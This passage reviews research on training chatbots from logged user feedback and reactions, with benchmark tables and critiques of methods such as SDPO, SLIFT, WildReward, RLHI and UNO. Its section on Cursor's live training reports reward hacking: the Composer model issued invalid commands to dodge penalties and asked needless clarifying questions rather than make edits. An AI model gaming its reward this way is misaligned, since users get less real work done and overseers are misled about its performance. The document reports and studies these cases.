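The second assumption also predicts the opposite of what happens in the YES-or-NO example. A user is likely to reply "I said YES or NO only" to a wordy answer and very unlikely to reply that way to a plain "YES". By Bayes' rule, the complaint is evidence that the model had written the wordy answer, and should raise that answer's probability. SDPO lowers it because the model is prompted to use the message as guidance, not to guess which answer the user had received. The formula therefore gives little reason to expect SDPO to work, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

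### Training on answers from other models

A deployed chatbot could train on its own answers, but the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than the model being trained. Correcting exactly for this difference would require the probabilities those models gave to their own tokens, which the log doesn't contain. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same loss to the logged answers and accept that this biases the training.

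The bias arises because the model trains on text it wouldn't have written. For example, the tenant's first complaint might train it to avoid a word it wasn't going to use and to continue an email it would never have begun, while its own typical mistakes go uncorrected.

Li and colleagues derive a limit on this bias:

```
‖ g_log − g_own ‖ ≤ 2 · G · D
```

- *g*_log is the average training step (the gradient) on logged answers, and *g*_own is the step on answers from the model itself.
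- *G* is the largest size that the gradient can have at any one position.
- *D* is the total variation distance between the partial answers in the log and those that the model would write. It is 0 if both are equally likely to contain any given text and 1 if they never overlap.

If *D* is 1, the limit is 2*G*, which restricts nothing because two steps of size *G* or less can't differ by more than 2*G*. Two models' answers to the same prompt usually stop matching word for word after a few tokens, so *D* is probably close to 1. The formula shows where the bias comes from, but not that it is small.

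The shortcut described above can also introduce error, because it matches the full loss on average only if the model being trained sampled the token. With logged answers, this requires sampling a new token at each position instead of reusing the logged one.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback. About 14,000 of the conversations in WildFeedback include a user message after an answer, and these gave about 50,000 training examples. Two of the models are versions of the open model Olmo3-7B, one taken after the SFT stage of its training and the other after DPO. For comparison, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat of the same size.

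The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval uses a script to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, so it doesn't need a judge.

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, LC | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
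| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

With WildFeedback, 15 of the 20 scores rose, two stayed the same and three fell. Most of the changes are small, and the paper gives only one result for each. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the two Olmo models' gains there amount to one or two more correct answers. Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is too large to be chance, but the researchers tuned the learning rate on this model, and its score on hard prompts fell by 1.2 points.

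Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret users' messages. Consistent with this, Hübotter and colleagues found that gains in programming grew with model size. The chat results are less clear, because Qwen3-8B improved on every test but gained much less than Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval 2.

Selecting conversations for their feedback also helped. Qwen3-8B scored higher on all five tests when trained on WildFeedback than on the random sample, which produced three small gains and two small losses. Random conversations did little harm, but there is only weak evidence that they helped. SDPO's main attraction is that it needs no feedback labels, but the better results came from conversations that had been selected using GPT-4's labels.

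The improvement doesn't come from imitating the logged answers, since supervised fine-tuning on them made Qwen3-4B much worse. Its IFEval score, for example, fell from 81.9 to 73.2.

It is less certain that the improvement comes from what the users wrote. A good test would pair each answer with a message from another conversation. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, ran the equivalent test in maths, where the teacher normally sees the correct solution to the problem. When they gave the teacher the solution to a different problem instead, the student improved at least as much in most cases. On one contest, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the right solutions and to 55.8% with solutions to other problems.

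Some of the benefit evidently came from how an example in the prompt changes the way the teacher answers. The choice of example still mattered, because physics solutions made the student worse. In chat, unrelated messages gave a near-zero signal and random conversations produced smaller gains. Both results suggest that content plays a larger part, but they don't replace the missing test.

### Tests with simulated users

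Kleine Buening and colleagues also used SDPO to adapt a model to one user's taste. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user, played by another model, who liked short, casual text. After 50 interactions, the judge preferred its summaries to the untrained model's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new one.

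The simulated user commented only on style, and the same model, Qwen3-8B, played both the user and the judge. Feedback from real users is much messier. Li and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max, a newer model from Alibaba, rate feedback in two other datasets. It rated 97.0% of the simulated feedback as relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 50.4% of the feedback from real WildChat users.

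### Sorting feedback by type

SDPO uses every relevant message to change how the model answers by default. Li and colleagues argue that this is right for some feedback but not for all of it. Their method, SLIFT, has a model split each user message into separate points and compare each one with the original request:

- Fix: every fully correct answer to the request must meet this point.
- Spec: the point is compatible with the request, but a correct answer could leave it out.
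- Null: the point is unclear, irrelevant, in conflict with the request, a separate request, or a reaction that asks for no change.

"It's the boiler, not the radiator" is a Fix, because the tenant named the boiler in her request. Her question about a deadline is a Spec, since an email to a landlord can be good without one. "Perfect, thank you" is a Null, so SLIFT doesn't use praise as a positive training signal. The model that assigns the labels isn't shown the answer, and it is instructed not to treat a user's later wish as evidence that the original request required it.

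The real conversations came from WildFB, a dataset that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat. Qwen3-8B extracted points from 15,000 examples and labelled 19.4% of the points as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, rather than a person, checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 83% to 85% of each type.

SLIFT then trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays unchanged. The first, called the Generalist, learns from Fix points through a modified form of SDPO:

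```
loss = average over positions of [ KL( p_G ‖ p_H ) + 0.5 · KL( p_G ‖ p_B ) ]
```

*p_G* stands for the Generalist's probabilities, *p_H* for those of the original model with the Fix points in its prompt, and *p_B* for those of the original model without them. The second term limits how far the Generalist moves. The loss is lowest when *p_G* is proportional to *p_H*^(2/3) · *p_B*^(1/3). In the YES-or-NO example, this would lower the comma's probability from 0.60 to about 0.14, whereas the target under plain SDPO is 0.05.

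The Specialist, the other adapter, learns from Spec points. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a change. If it suggests a change, the Generalist revises the answer once. For the tenant's email, the Specialist might suggest adding a deadline. The original model prepares the training examples for both adapters, so no stronger model is involved.

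### Results of selective training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Mistral AI's Ministral3-14B on the 15,000 examples. They compared SLIFT with plain SDPO, and with SFT and DPO on answers the model had rewritten to suit the feedback. The table's last column shows how often Peng and colleagues' reward model preferred the new answer to the logged one. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Model | Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, LC | MMLU-Pro | Preferred to logged answer |
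|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 77.4% |
| | SFT | 81.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 76.9% |
| | DPO | 82.0 | 43.8 | 61.9 | 77.1% |
| | SDPO | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 | 75.7% |
| | SLIFT, Generalist only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 77.5% |
| | SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 | 78.8% |
| Ministral3-14B | None | 65.9 | 63.8 | 52.3 | 80.0% |
| | SFT | 64.7 | 62.5 | 51.6 | 79.7% |
| | DPO | 65.0 | 62.9 | 51.8 | 79.8% |
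| | SDPO | 63.5 | 60.8 | 50.5 | 78.2% |
| | SLIFT, Generalist only | 67.3 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 80.8% |
| | SLIFT | 69.7 | 66.4 | 52.2 | 81.1% |

SLIFT raised both models' IFEval scores by almost four points and their AlpacaEval 2 scores by about three. Some of this gain comes from the Specialist, which gives the model a second chance to improve its answer. The other methods had no such step, so it would have been useful to compare SLIFT with the untrained model revising its own answers. The Specialist rarely intervened. With Ministral, it changed about 12% of answers on AlpacaEval 2 and none on MMLU-Pro. It also needed examples of when to leave an answer alone. Without them, Ministral's IFEval score fell to 57.6.

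The Generalist alone is the fairer comparison with SDPO, and it beat the untrained models on every test except MMLU-Pro, where it scored 0.1 or 0.2 points lower. To check whether sorting mattered, Li and colleagues also trained the Generalist on both Fix and Spec points. This lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 47.0 to 44.6, almost the same as without training, but raised Ministral's slightly, from 64.3 to 64.6. Keeping optional wishes out of the default behavior therefore clearly helped only Qwen3-8B.

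The Generalist did better than plain SDPO even with Spec points included. This may be due to leaving out Null points, the term that limits its movement, the fixed teacher or a learning rate ten times higher. None of the ablations isolates these differences.

Plain SDPO lowered all eight scores in Li and colleagues' experiment, while Qwen3-8B had improved on every test in Kleine Buening and colleagues' main experiment. Li and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, but a different selection of WildChat messages. They also trained an adapter, apparently instead of the full model, and averaged the loss over each answer's length. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and researchers proposing a new method have less reason to tune the older ones.

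Answers from other models can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment in which simulated users reacted to each model's own answers. On a benchmark built for that setting, SDPO barely changed Qwen3-8B's average score (from 49.2 to 49.6) and lowered Ministral's from 49.8 to 48.7, while SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's score to 55.9 and Ministral's to 53.2.

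## Reward models and reinforcement learning from logged conversations

A fixed set of preference pairs covers only the answers it contains. A reward model trained on users' reactions can score new answers to any request, including those the chatbot writes during training, so training can continue beyond the logged answers.

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model of this kind, WildReward, on WildChat. Jin and colleagues instead gave an existing reward model a summary of each user's past conversations. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026; not the team behind DRIFT) turned feedback into written rules and trained on those. All three teams report improvements. Only Jin and colleagues tested how much depended on what users wrote, and most of their improvement remained without it. Two companies have also trained models on the reactions of live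 users.

### WildReward's graded labels

WildReward learns from single answers, each with a grade for how the user reacted. After gpt-oss-120b had sorted users' replies into five levels, Peng and colleagues dropped the neutral ones and numbered the rest:

1. Explicit rejection
2. Error correction
3. Positive engagement
4. Explicit satisfaction

The tenant's radiator email would get a grade of 2 and the draft with the Friday deadline a 4. The reward model is trained to predict the grade from the conversation, the request and the answer, without the user's reaction.

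The grades partly reflect how people complain. If the tenant had written only "No, that's not what I need", the same radiator email would have got a 1.

The main protections against noise are an instruction telling the labeller to choose neutral when in doubt and a check for complaints about justified refusals. Before labelling, the researchers also used hand-written rules to remove answers of fewer than ten words, questions about the model's identity, and requests that needed images, web searches or outside documents.

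The final dataset has surprisingly many positive grades. In the three-level trial, negative replies outnumbered positive ones by 17 to 1. In the final data the ratio was only about 3 to 1, even before the researchers relabelled some neutral messages as positive. (The relabelling enlarged the positive group by 29%, so it had about 42,000 examples before, against roughly 131,000 negative ones.)

Both prompts require clear approval, so the most likely explanation is the five-level prompt's fallback rule for unclear messages. If so, most of the positive grades reflect gpt-oss-120b's assessment of the answer rather than the user's. Peng and colleagues don't report how often the labeller used this rule.

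### How the reward model learns

The training method, ordinal regression, replaces the four grades with three yes-or-no questions: is the grade above 1, above 2, and above 3? For an example *x* with grade *y*, the loss and the final score are:

```
loss = − Σ (k = 1 to 3) [ I(y > k) · log P(y > k | x)
                          + (1 − I(y > k)) · log( 1 − P(y > k | x) ) ]

score = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)
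```

*I* is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *P* is the model's estimated probability that the statement is true.

Suppose the model gives the radiator email probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, for a score of 2.7. The true grade is 2, so the right answers are yes, no and no, and the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.4 − log 0.8, or about 1.24. Most of the loss comes from the second question, so training mainly lowers the 0.6.

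This method uses the order of the grades without assuming that they are equally far apart. It also puts all answers on one scale. Reward models trained on pairs learn only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so their scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

### Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks

Peng and colleagues trained two versions, based on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with eight reward models trained on preference pairs. Most of the tests check whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of both versions and five of the eight other models.

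| | WildReward-4B | WildReward-8B | ArmoRM, 8B | Athene-RM, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Nemotron, 70B | INF-ORM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 83.6 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 82.0 | 83.5 | 80.4 | 89.8 | 79.4 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 77.0 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 68.6 | 69.7 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 62.8 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
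| PPE, human | 61.6 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 64.6 | 61.0 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 63.6 | 65.6 | 60.6 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 61.1 | 66.0 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 70.2 |

WildReward-8B has the highest score of all ten models on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style and pick the factually right answer. It also leads narrowly on PPE's correctness tests. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long but wrong answers, which would teach the model not to reward length. On RewardBench, however, WildReward-8B beats only Athene-RM.

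It is also only average on PPE's human preference test, where a model trained on ordinary users' reactions might be expected to do best.

The comparison doesn't show that users' reactions are as good as preference pairs, because the other models also use older base models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. A fairer test would train the same Qwen3 model on a standard set of preference pairs.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether WildReward could distinguish answers users had liked from those they had disliked, using 948 examples from a held-out part of WildChat. It did much better than the conventional models. The same pipeline labelled the training data and the test, though, so the test shares any biases WildReward learned from gpt-oss-120b. Two of the researchers checked the complaints by hand and removed those that reflected personal taste, but they didn't check the positive labels in the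 same way.

The number of users mattered as well as the number of examples. In every comparison between training sets of equal size, the set with ten times as many users produced the better reward model. This is another reason to limit heavy users' share of WildChat.

None of these experiments removes the users' replies. The researchers could have had gpt-oss-120b grade the same answers without seeing the users' replies, then trained a second reward model on those grades.

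### Training a chat model with WildReward

Peng and colleagues used WildReward with DPO to test whether it could improve a chat model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts from Infinity Instruct, a public set of instructions. WildReward scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair. In this "online" version of DPO, the model kept writing new answers as it improved. In the offline version, it wrote four answers per prompt before training began.

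| Test | No further training | Offline, WildReward | Online, ArmoRM | Online, WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 33.1 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Mean | 58.1 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

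(GSM8K and MATH-500 are maths tests. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.)

Online training with WildReward raised the mean score by 4.5 points, about twice as much as training with ArmoRM. The gain extended to maths and instruction following, where scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. But ArmoRM is a weak baseline, with the lowest score of the eight conventional models on three of the seven reward-model tests. Athene-RM or INF-ORM would have made a stronger comparison.

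Offline training barely helped. Peng and colleagues suspect that as the model changed, the stored answers no longer resembled what it would write, though choosing from four answers instead of eight may also have made the pairs less informative. They didn't try full reinforcement learning because they considered it too expensive and hard to keep stable.

### Rewrites and rewards for individual users

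WildReward learns what users like on average. Jin and colleagues designed Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) to teach a model what each individual user likes. A language model first reads a user's past messages and writes a persona, which is a list of up to five points about how that person likes to be answered. If the tenant had often asked for shorter drafts, her persona might include "prefers short, practical emails".

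The approach has two versions:

- In user-guided rewrites, the model revises an answer after reading the user's next message. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the earlier one the rejected answer.
- In user-based rewards, the model writes 64 answers to a request. Athene-RM scores them with the persona in its prompt, and the best and worst form a pair. This also works for requests that got no reaction.

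Both versions use DPO, offline for the rewrites and online for the rewards. They change the formula only by adding the persona *p* to the prompt, so π(*y*|*x*) becomes π(*y*|*x*, *p*). In the online version, a user's feedback affects the reward only through the persona, because Athene-RM wasn't trained on these conversations.

The training data came from English WildChat conversations of at most ten turns. Jin and colleagues kept users with between 3 and 100 conversations, removed the Midjourney template, and used a language model to select users who gave meaningful feedback. The rewrites used data from 1,268 users.

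They also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, so that it wouldn't just learn to imitate ChatGPT. This makes any improvement easier to interpret, but the users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers. If Llama's first email to the landlord was already about the boiler, which is possible, then "No, it's the boiler, not the radiator" would be feedback on a mistake Llama hadn't made.

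Personas are useful only if people want different things. Judging by the personas of 5,000 sampled WildChat users, 50% preferred full answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so no single length suits everyone. They disagreed much less about tone, with 85% preferring a serious style and 5% a casual one.

### Results for individual users

For their user-level test, WildChat UserEval, Jin and colleagues picked 100 users with at least ten conversations each. They held out each user's last five conversations and used the earlier ones to write a persona. The model answered every user message in the held-out conversations. OpenAI's o3 then compared each answer with ChatGPT's original and judged which suited the persona better, which followed the request better, and which the user would prefer overall.

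The table gives the share of comparisons each model won when it answered without a persona in its prompt. The last two columns are standard benchmarks. Two rows are controls. In "rewrites from scratch", the model wrote a new answer without seeing the old answer or the feedback, and "general rewards" used Athene-RM without personas.

| Training | Suits persona | Follows request | Overall | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Arena-Hard |
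|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| General rewards | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| User-based rewards | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Rewrites from scratch raised the overall win rate by 13.8 points, and adding the user's feedback and the old answer raised it by another 5.7 points. About 70% of the gain came without the user's words, as did over 95% of the gain on the two standard benchmarks. Some of the 5.7 points may not be due to the feedback, since seeing the old answer could help by itself. Having the model revise its old answer without the feedback would have separated the two effects.

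The extra gain was larger for opening requests (9.8 points) than for later messages (4.0). That fits the idea that a model can learn from complaints to anticipate what people will ask for next, such as a deadline in an email to a landlord.

Training with personas had a similarly specific effect. It raised the score for suiting the persona by 8.3 points and the overall score by 3.4, but changed scores on standard benchmarks by less than a point. The test favors this training, though, because the judge's personas came from the same prompt as those used in training.

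Ten people standing in for the original users also compared answers, 50 each, and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They didn't compare RLHI with the two controls, so only o3's judgements support the extra benefit of feedback and personas.

Most of the gain from user-guided rewrites also depended on a conventional reward model, Athene-RM. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that it scored below the original. They also discarded pairs with a large gap in scores, or with a short or very low-scoring rejected answer, as signs of an unclear prompt. Without these filters, training on users' feedback added only 2.5 points on UserEval and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks. With them, it added around 22 points on each, according to the results tables.

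### Reasoning with simulated complaints

The reasoning results come from simulated rather than real conversations. Jin and colleagues found no public log of people discussing hard problems with a model, so they took 10,000 wrong solutions from PRM800K, a set of maths solutions in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first mistake with a message such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Llama revised the solution, and the researchers trained Llama on the resulting pairs, without using personas.

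| | Minerva | OlympiadBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.2 | 14.5 | 26.3 | 44.9 | 26.5 |
| After training | 25.4 | 18.4 | 33.1 | 50.1 | 31.8 |

The improvement extended from maths (the first two tests) to science and general knowledge, and was measured by accuracy rather than a judge's opinion. But the simulated users always knew where the first error was because annotators had already found it, and few real users could reliably find it themselves. There was also no run in which Llama revised its solutions without being told where the error was, so the table doesn't show how much that information helped.

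### Turning feedback into rules

Wang and colleagues' system, UNO, stores a user's feedback as short rules. From a tenant's feedback on a draft email, it might extract "Write about the boiler", "Keep the email short" and "Include a deadline". It discards conversations that yield no rules. For the others, the model revises its first answer to follow the rules, and the two versions form a preference pair.

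UNO then has to decide which feedback to trust. A rule that surprises the model may teach it something new, or may be noise. Wang and colleagues call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" and handle it in four steps:

1. UNO groups conversations with similar requests and rules.
2. For each request, the model predicts the rules without seeing the feedback. A second model measures how far these are from the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for a group is its "cognitive gap".
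3. If the gap is 0.45 or less, UNO trains an adapter on the group's pairs with DPO and an added term for imitating the preferred answers. It keeps the adapter only if its answers beat the original model's in more than 53% of comparisons. The original model is the judge, with the users' rules as its guide.
4. If the gap is larger, or the adapter fails this test, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic reads a draft and suggests rules, and the original model revises the draft.

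A new request goes to the group with the most similar requests. If none is close enough, the original model answers alone.

Wang and colleagues justify trusting small gaps with Bayes' rule:

```
P(noise | small gap) = 1 / ( 1 + [α / (1 − α)] · [H / N] )
```

Here α is the share of good feedback in the log, and *H* and *N* are the probabilities that good and noisy feedback have a small gap. If half of the feedback is good and good feedback is ten times as likely to have a small gap, 9% of the small-gap feedback is noise. The formula is correct, but the researchers assume that *H* is much larger than *N* without measuring it. UNO also directly trains the model's answers only on feedback that the model could largely have predicted, which is the feedback it can learn the least from.

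Wang and colleagues found that measuring the gap mainly saved training time. It made little difference to quality, because the win-rate test in step 3 caught the failed adapters anyway. They also report that the gap identified groups suited to direct training slightly better than the model's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.861, where 1 is perfect). But with Qwen3-8B there were only 12 groups, six of each kind, giving 36 possible comparisons between the kinds. The scores equal 32/36 and 31/36, so they differ by one comparison.

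### Results against retrieval and memory systems

The main test was MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the users and reacts to each system's own answers. Wang and colleagues compared UNO with two retrieval methods, which add similar past conversations to the prompt, and five memory systems, which store and organise past conversations. The table gives combined scores by length of input and output. For the retrieval methods and the memory systems, it shows the best result from each group in each column.

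| Model | Method | Short in, long out | Short in, short out | Long in, long out | Long in, short out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 74.4 | 72.4 | 63.4 | 46.9 |
| | Best retrieval or memory | 74.6 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 48.4 |
| | Best of SFT and DPO on all pairs | 70.4 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 48.8 |
| | UNO | 77.1 | 76.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 | Untrained | 66.7 | 72.2 | 57.1 | 46.5 |
| | Best retrieval or memory | 69.3 | 72.8 | 54.4 | 43.3 |
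| | Best of SFT and DPO on all pairs | 67.2 | 71.9 | 55.6 | 39.0 |
| | UNO | 70.7 | 73.2 | 57.8 | 52.6 |

UNO has the best score in every column, but the alternatives were weak. Adding old conversations to the prompt often made the models worse. UNO's gains over the untrained models range from 0.8 to 6.1 points, and only four of the eight are statistically significant. Using the critic also made answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

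MemoryBench's simulated users may complain about different things than real users do, even though people couldn't tell its simulated logs from real ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained on 1,200 real examples from Peng and colleagues' WildChat data. UNO again beat the alternatives, this time as judged by WildReward-8B, a reward model that was also trained on WildChat reactions. Any bias in Peng and colleagues' labels could therefore have affected the result.

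Wang and colleagues tested UNO without the grouping, without the critic and without the directly trained adapters, and it scored lower each time. They didn't test it without the users' feedback. They could have done this by training on the model's own rules, which it had already written for every request in step 2, and the comparison would have shown what the users' rules added.

### How the three approaches compare

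| | WildReward | RLHI | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains of the user's message | A grade from 1 to 4 | The full text for rewrites, a persona of up to five points for rewards | A list of rules |
| Whose preferences it learns | Users in general | Each user's | Those of people with similar requests |
| Closest test of what feedback adds | None | Rewrites from scratch, and rewards without personas | None |
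| Role of simulated users | None | The reasoning results | The main benchmark |
| Role of LLM judges | Two of the six tests of the trained chat model | UserEval and the standard benchmarks | Checking adapters and some benchmark tasks |

The methods in the table seem to trade off how much information they keep against how widely they apply. WildReward discards the most information, but its scores apply to any prompt, while RLHI keeps the most but needs a user's history to write a persona, which a new user doesn't have. All three methods reduce a message to a signal about the whole answer, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to adjust individual tokens.

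### Training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if tests show no serious decline. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained, which public logs can't offer.

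Cursor compared versions by assigning them to different users. With the newly trained version, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. No other published result covered here shows live users complaining less after such training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback, because the reward also drew on other behavior. The post also doesn't explain how Cursor detects dissatisfaction. The new version responded 10.3% faster, which could have pleased users by itself.

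The model also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues corrected the reward both times. They argue that real users make such exploits easier to notice, but they found the second one by monitoring how often the model edited code.

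Meta has trained a chatbot on a simpler signal, the "Love" emoji that users can give an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a user will give one, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, Love reactions rose by 28%, though the researchers warn that the chatbot could learn to exploit this reward. Users give this feedback with a button rather than in the text of the conversation. The result shows that training on users' reactions can produce more of them, but not that the answers were more useful.

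Both companies have far more users than someone who runs a small model for their own work and may react to each result only once. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, point out that one reaction to one attempt doesn't show whether another attempt would have been better. In their method, the model retries each task in a copy of the original workspace and scores the new attempts itself, using the user's feedback on the first attempt as a guide. Two small models improved more with this method than with the alternatives, but the users in these tests were simulated.

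## Whether the content of a complaint helps, and whether judges can tell

A complaint marks an answer as bad and often describes a better one. Two research groups have tested whether the description is useful by having a model rewrite rejected answers with and without it. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that the description often didn't help, and called users' feedback a noisy learning signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that it does help, and that automated judges fail to detect the improvement.

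There is good evidence that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to. The evidence that such repairs make better training data is much weaker, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

### Rewriting with the complaint or from scratch

Liu and colleagues used their detector to collect, from each main log, 1,000 answers that had apparently drawn a complaint. GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements for each answer. It was given the request, the old answer and the complaint for the complaint-based version, and only the request for the version from scratch. If the tenant complained about the missing deadline, the complaint-based email could include one, while the email from scratch would have one only if GPT-4o-mini happened to add it.

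The reward model FsfairX then scored the answers, once with the complaint added to the request and once with the request alone. The table shows how often the first answer in each comparison scored higher.

| Comparison | LMSYS-Chat-1M, complaint shown | LMSYS-Chat-1M, hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch over old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
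| Complaint-based over old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Complaint-based over from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Old model's reply to the complaint over its old answer | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

The third row shows the main result. Even when FsfairX was given the complaint, it didn't tend to give higher scores to the answers that took the complaint into account. With 1,000 pairs, chance could move a figure by about three points, so 48% is a tie and 44% is a small loss.

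The figures are much lower with the complaint hidden. Some drop is expected, because a reward model that isn't shown the tenant's request for a deadline has no basis for rewarding one. But an unrequested deadline wouldn't make an email worse than an older model's, so this doesn't explain why WildChat's complaint-based answers won only 46% of comparisons with the old ones, when GPT-4o-mini's answers from scratch won 90%. GPT-4o-mini may often have written a reply to the complaint ("He should reply by Friday") instead of a full new answer. The last row shows the same pattern for answers that actually were replies to the complaint.

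The first row also casts doubt on whether the complaints picked out bad answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers written from scratch beat the old ones 88% of the time in both logs when the prompts were chosen at random, and 86% and 90% of the time when the prompts had led to complaints. If the old answers that drew complaints had been unusually bad, they should have been easier to beat.

Two features of the design put the complaint-based answers at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini was given the old answer when writing them, so it may have kept some of that answer's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version that included the old answer but not the complaint, which would have separated the effects of the two. The detector's false alarms also do more harm to these answers than to those written from scratch. If a user asked for an email and then asked about train times, and the detector mistook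 the second question for a complaint, the rewritten email might mention trains, while the version from scratch would be unaffected.

Another feature has the opposite effect. GPT-4o-mini wrote the version from scratch using only one user message, without the earlier conversation. If that message was "Make it shorter", the model had no text to shorten.

### Training on the rewrites

Liu and colleagues next used supervised fine-tuning to train Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on GPT-4o-mini's answers, with 20,000 conversations per training set. The table gives the average scores from five runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

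| Test | Model and log | Random prompts, from scratch | Complaint prompts, from scratch | Complaint prompts, complaint-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| | Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| | Mistral-7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| | Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | Vicuna-7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
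| | Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| | Mistral-7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
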